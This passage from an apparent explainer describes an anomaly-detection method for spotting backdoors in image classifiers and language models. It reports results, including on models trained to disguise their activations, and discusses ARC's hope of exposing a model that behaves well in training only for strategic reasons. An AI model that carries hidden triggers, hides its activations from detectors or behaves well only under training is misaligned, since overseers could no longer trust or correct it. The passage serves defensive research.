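over the trusted examples. Suppose four nudges change the loss on a trusted aeroplane by +2, −1, +1 and −2 units. If they change the loss on a new picture by +4, −2, +2 and −4, the correlation is 1, which suggests that the model relies on the same weights for both. If the changes are +1, +2, −2 and −1, the correlation is 0, and the model may have said "aeroplane" for another reason.

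Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden triggers trained into a model, such as a small checkerboard that makes an image classifier output "aeroplane". Across seven attacks and four image datasets, the method averaged 0.93 on a 0-to-1 measure of stopping attacks without losing accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was at least 98% for every type of backdoor tested, including on models trained to disguise their activations. They describe their evidence for adversarial and OOD images as preliminary.

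This method is unusually well suited to detecting backdoors. A backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour untouched, so it tends to depend on weights that ordinary inputs hardly use. But when a classifier calls a fox a dog because of its fur and muzzle, it is relying on its usual reasons for that label. The CoinRun agent also runs past the coin for the same reason that it ran right in training. A detector of unusual reasons could well miss both errors, because each system is using its usual reasons where they no longer fit.

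ARC hopes the technique might eventually expose a capable model that behaves well in training only for strategic reasons and then stops. That would extrapolate from measurements on planted triggers and on small models that researchers had taught rules, where the researchers knew which outputs to look for. Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable of Johnston and colleagues' two models, but two models can't establish a trend. The timing of a warning also matters, because ARC plans to shut the system down when one comes and retrain it on the flagged case, and it concedes that in some high-stakes settings even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.
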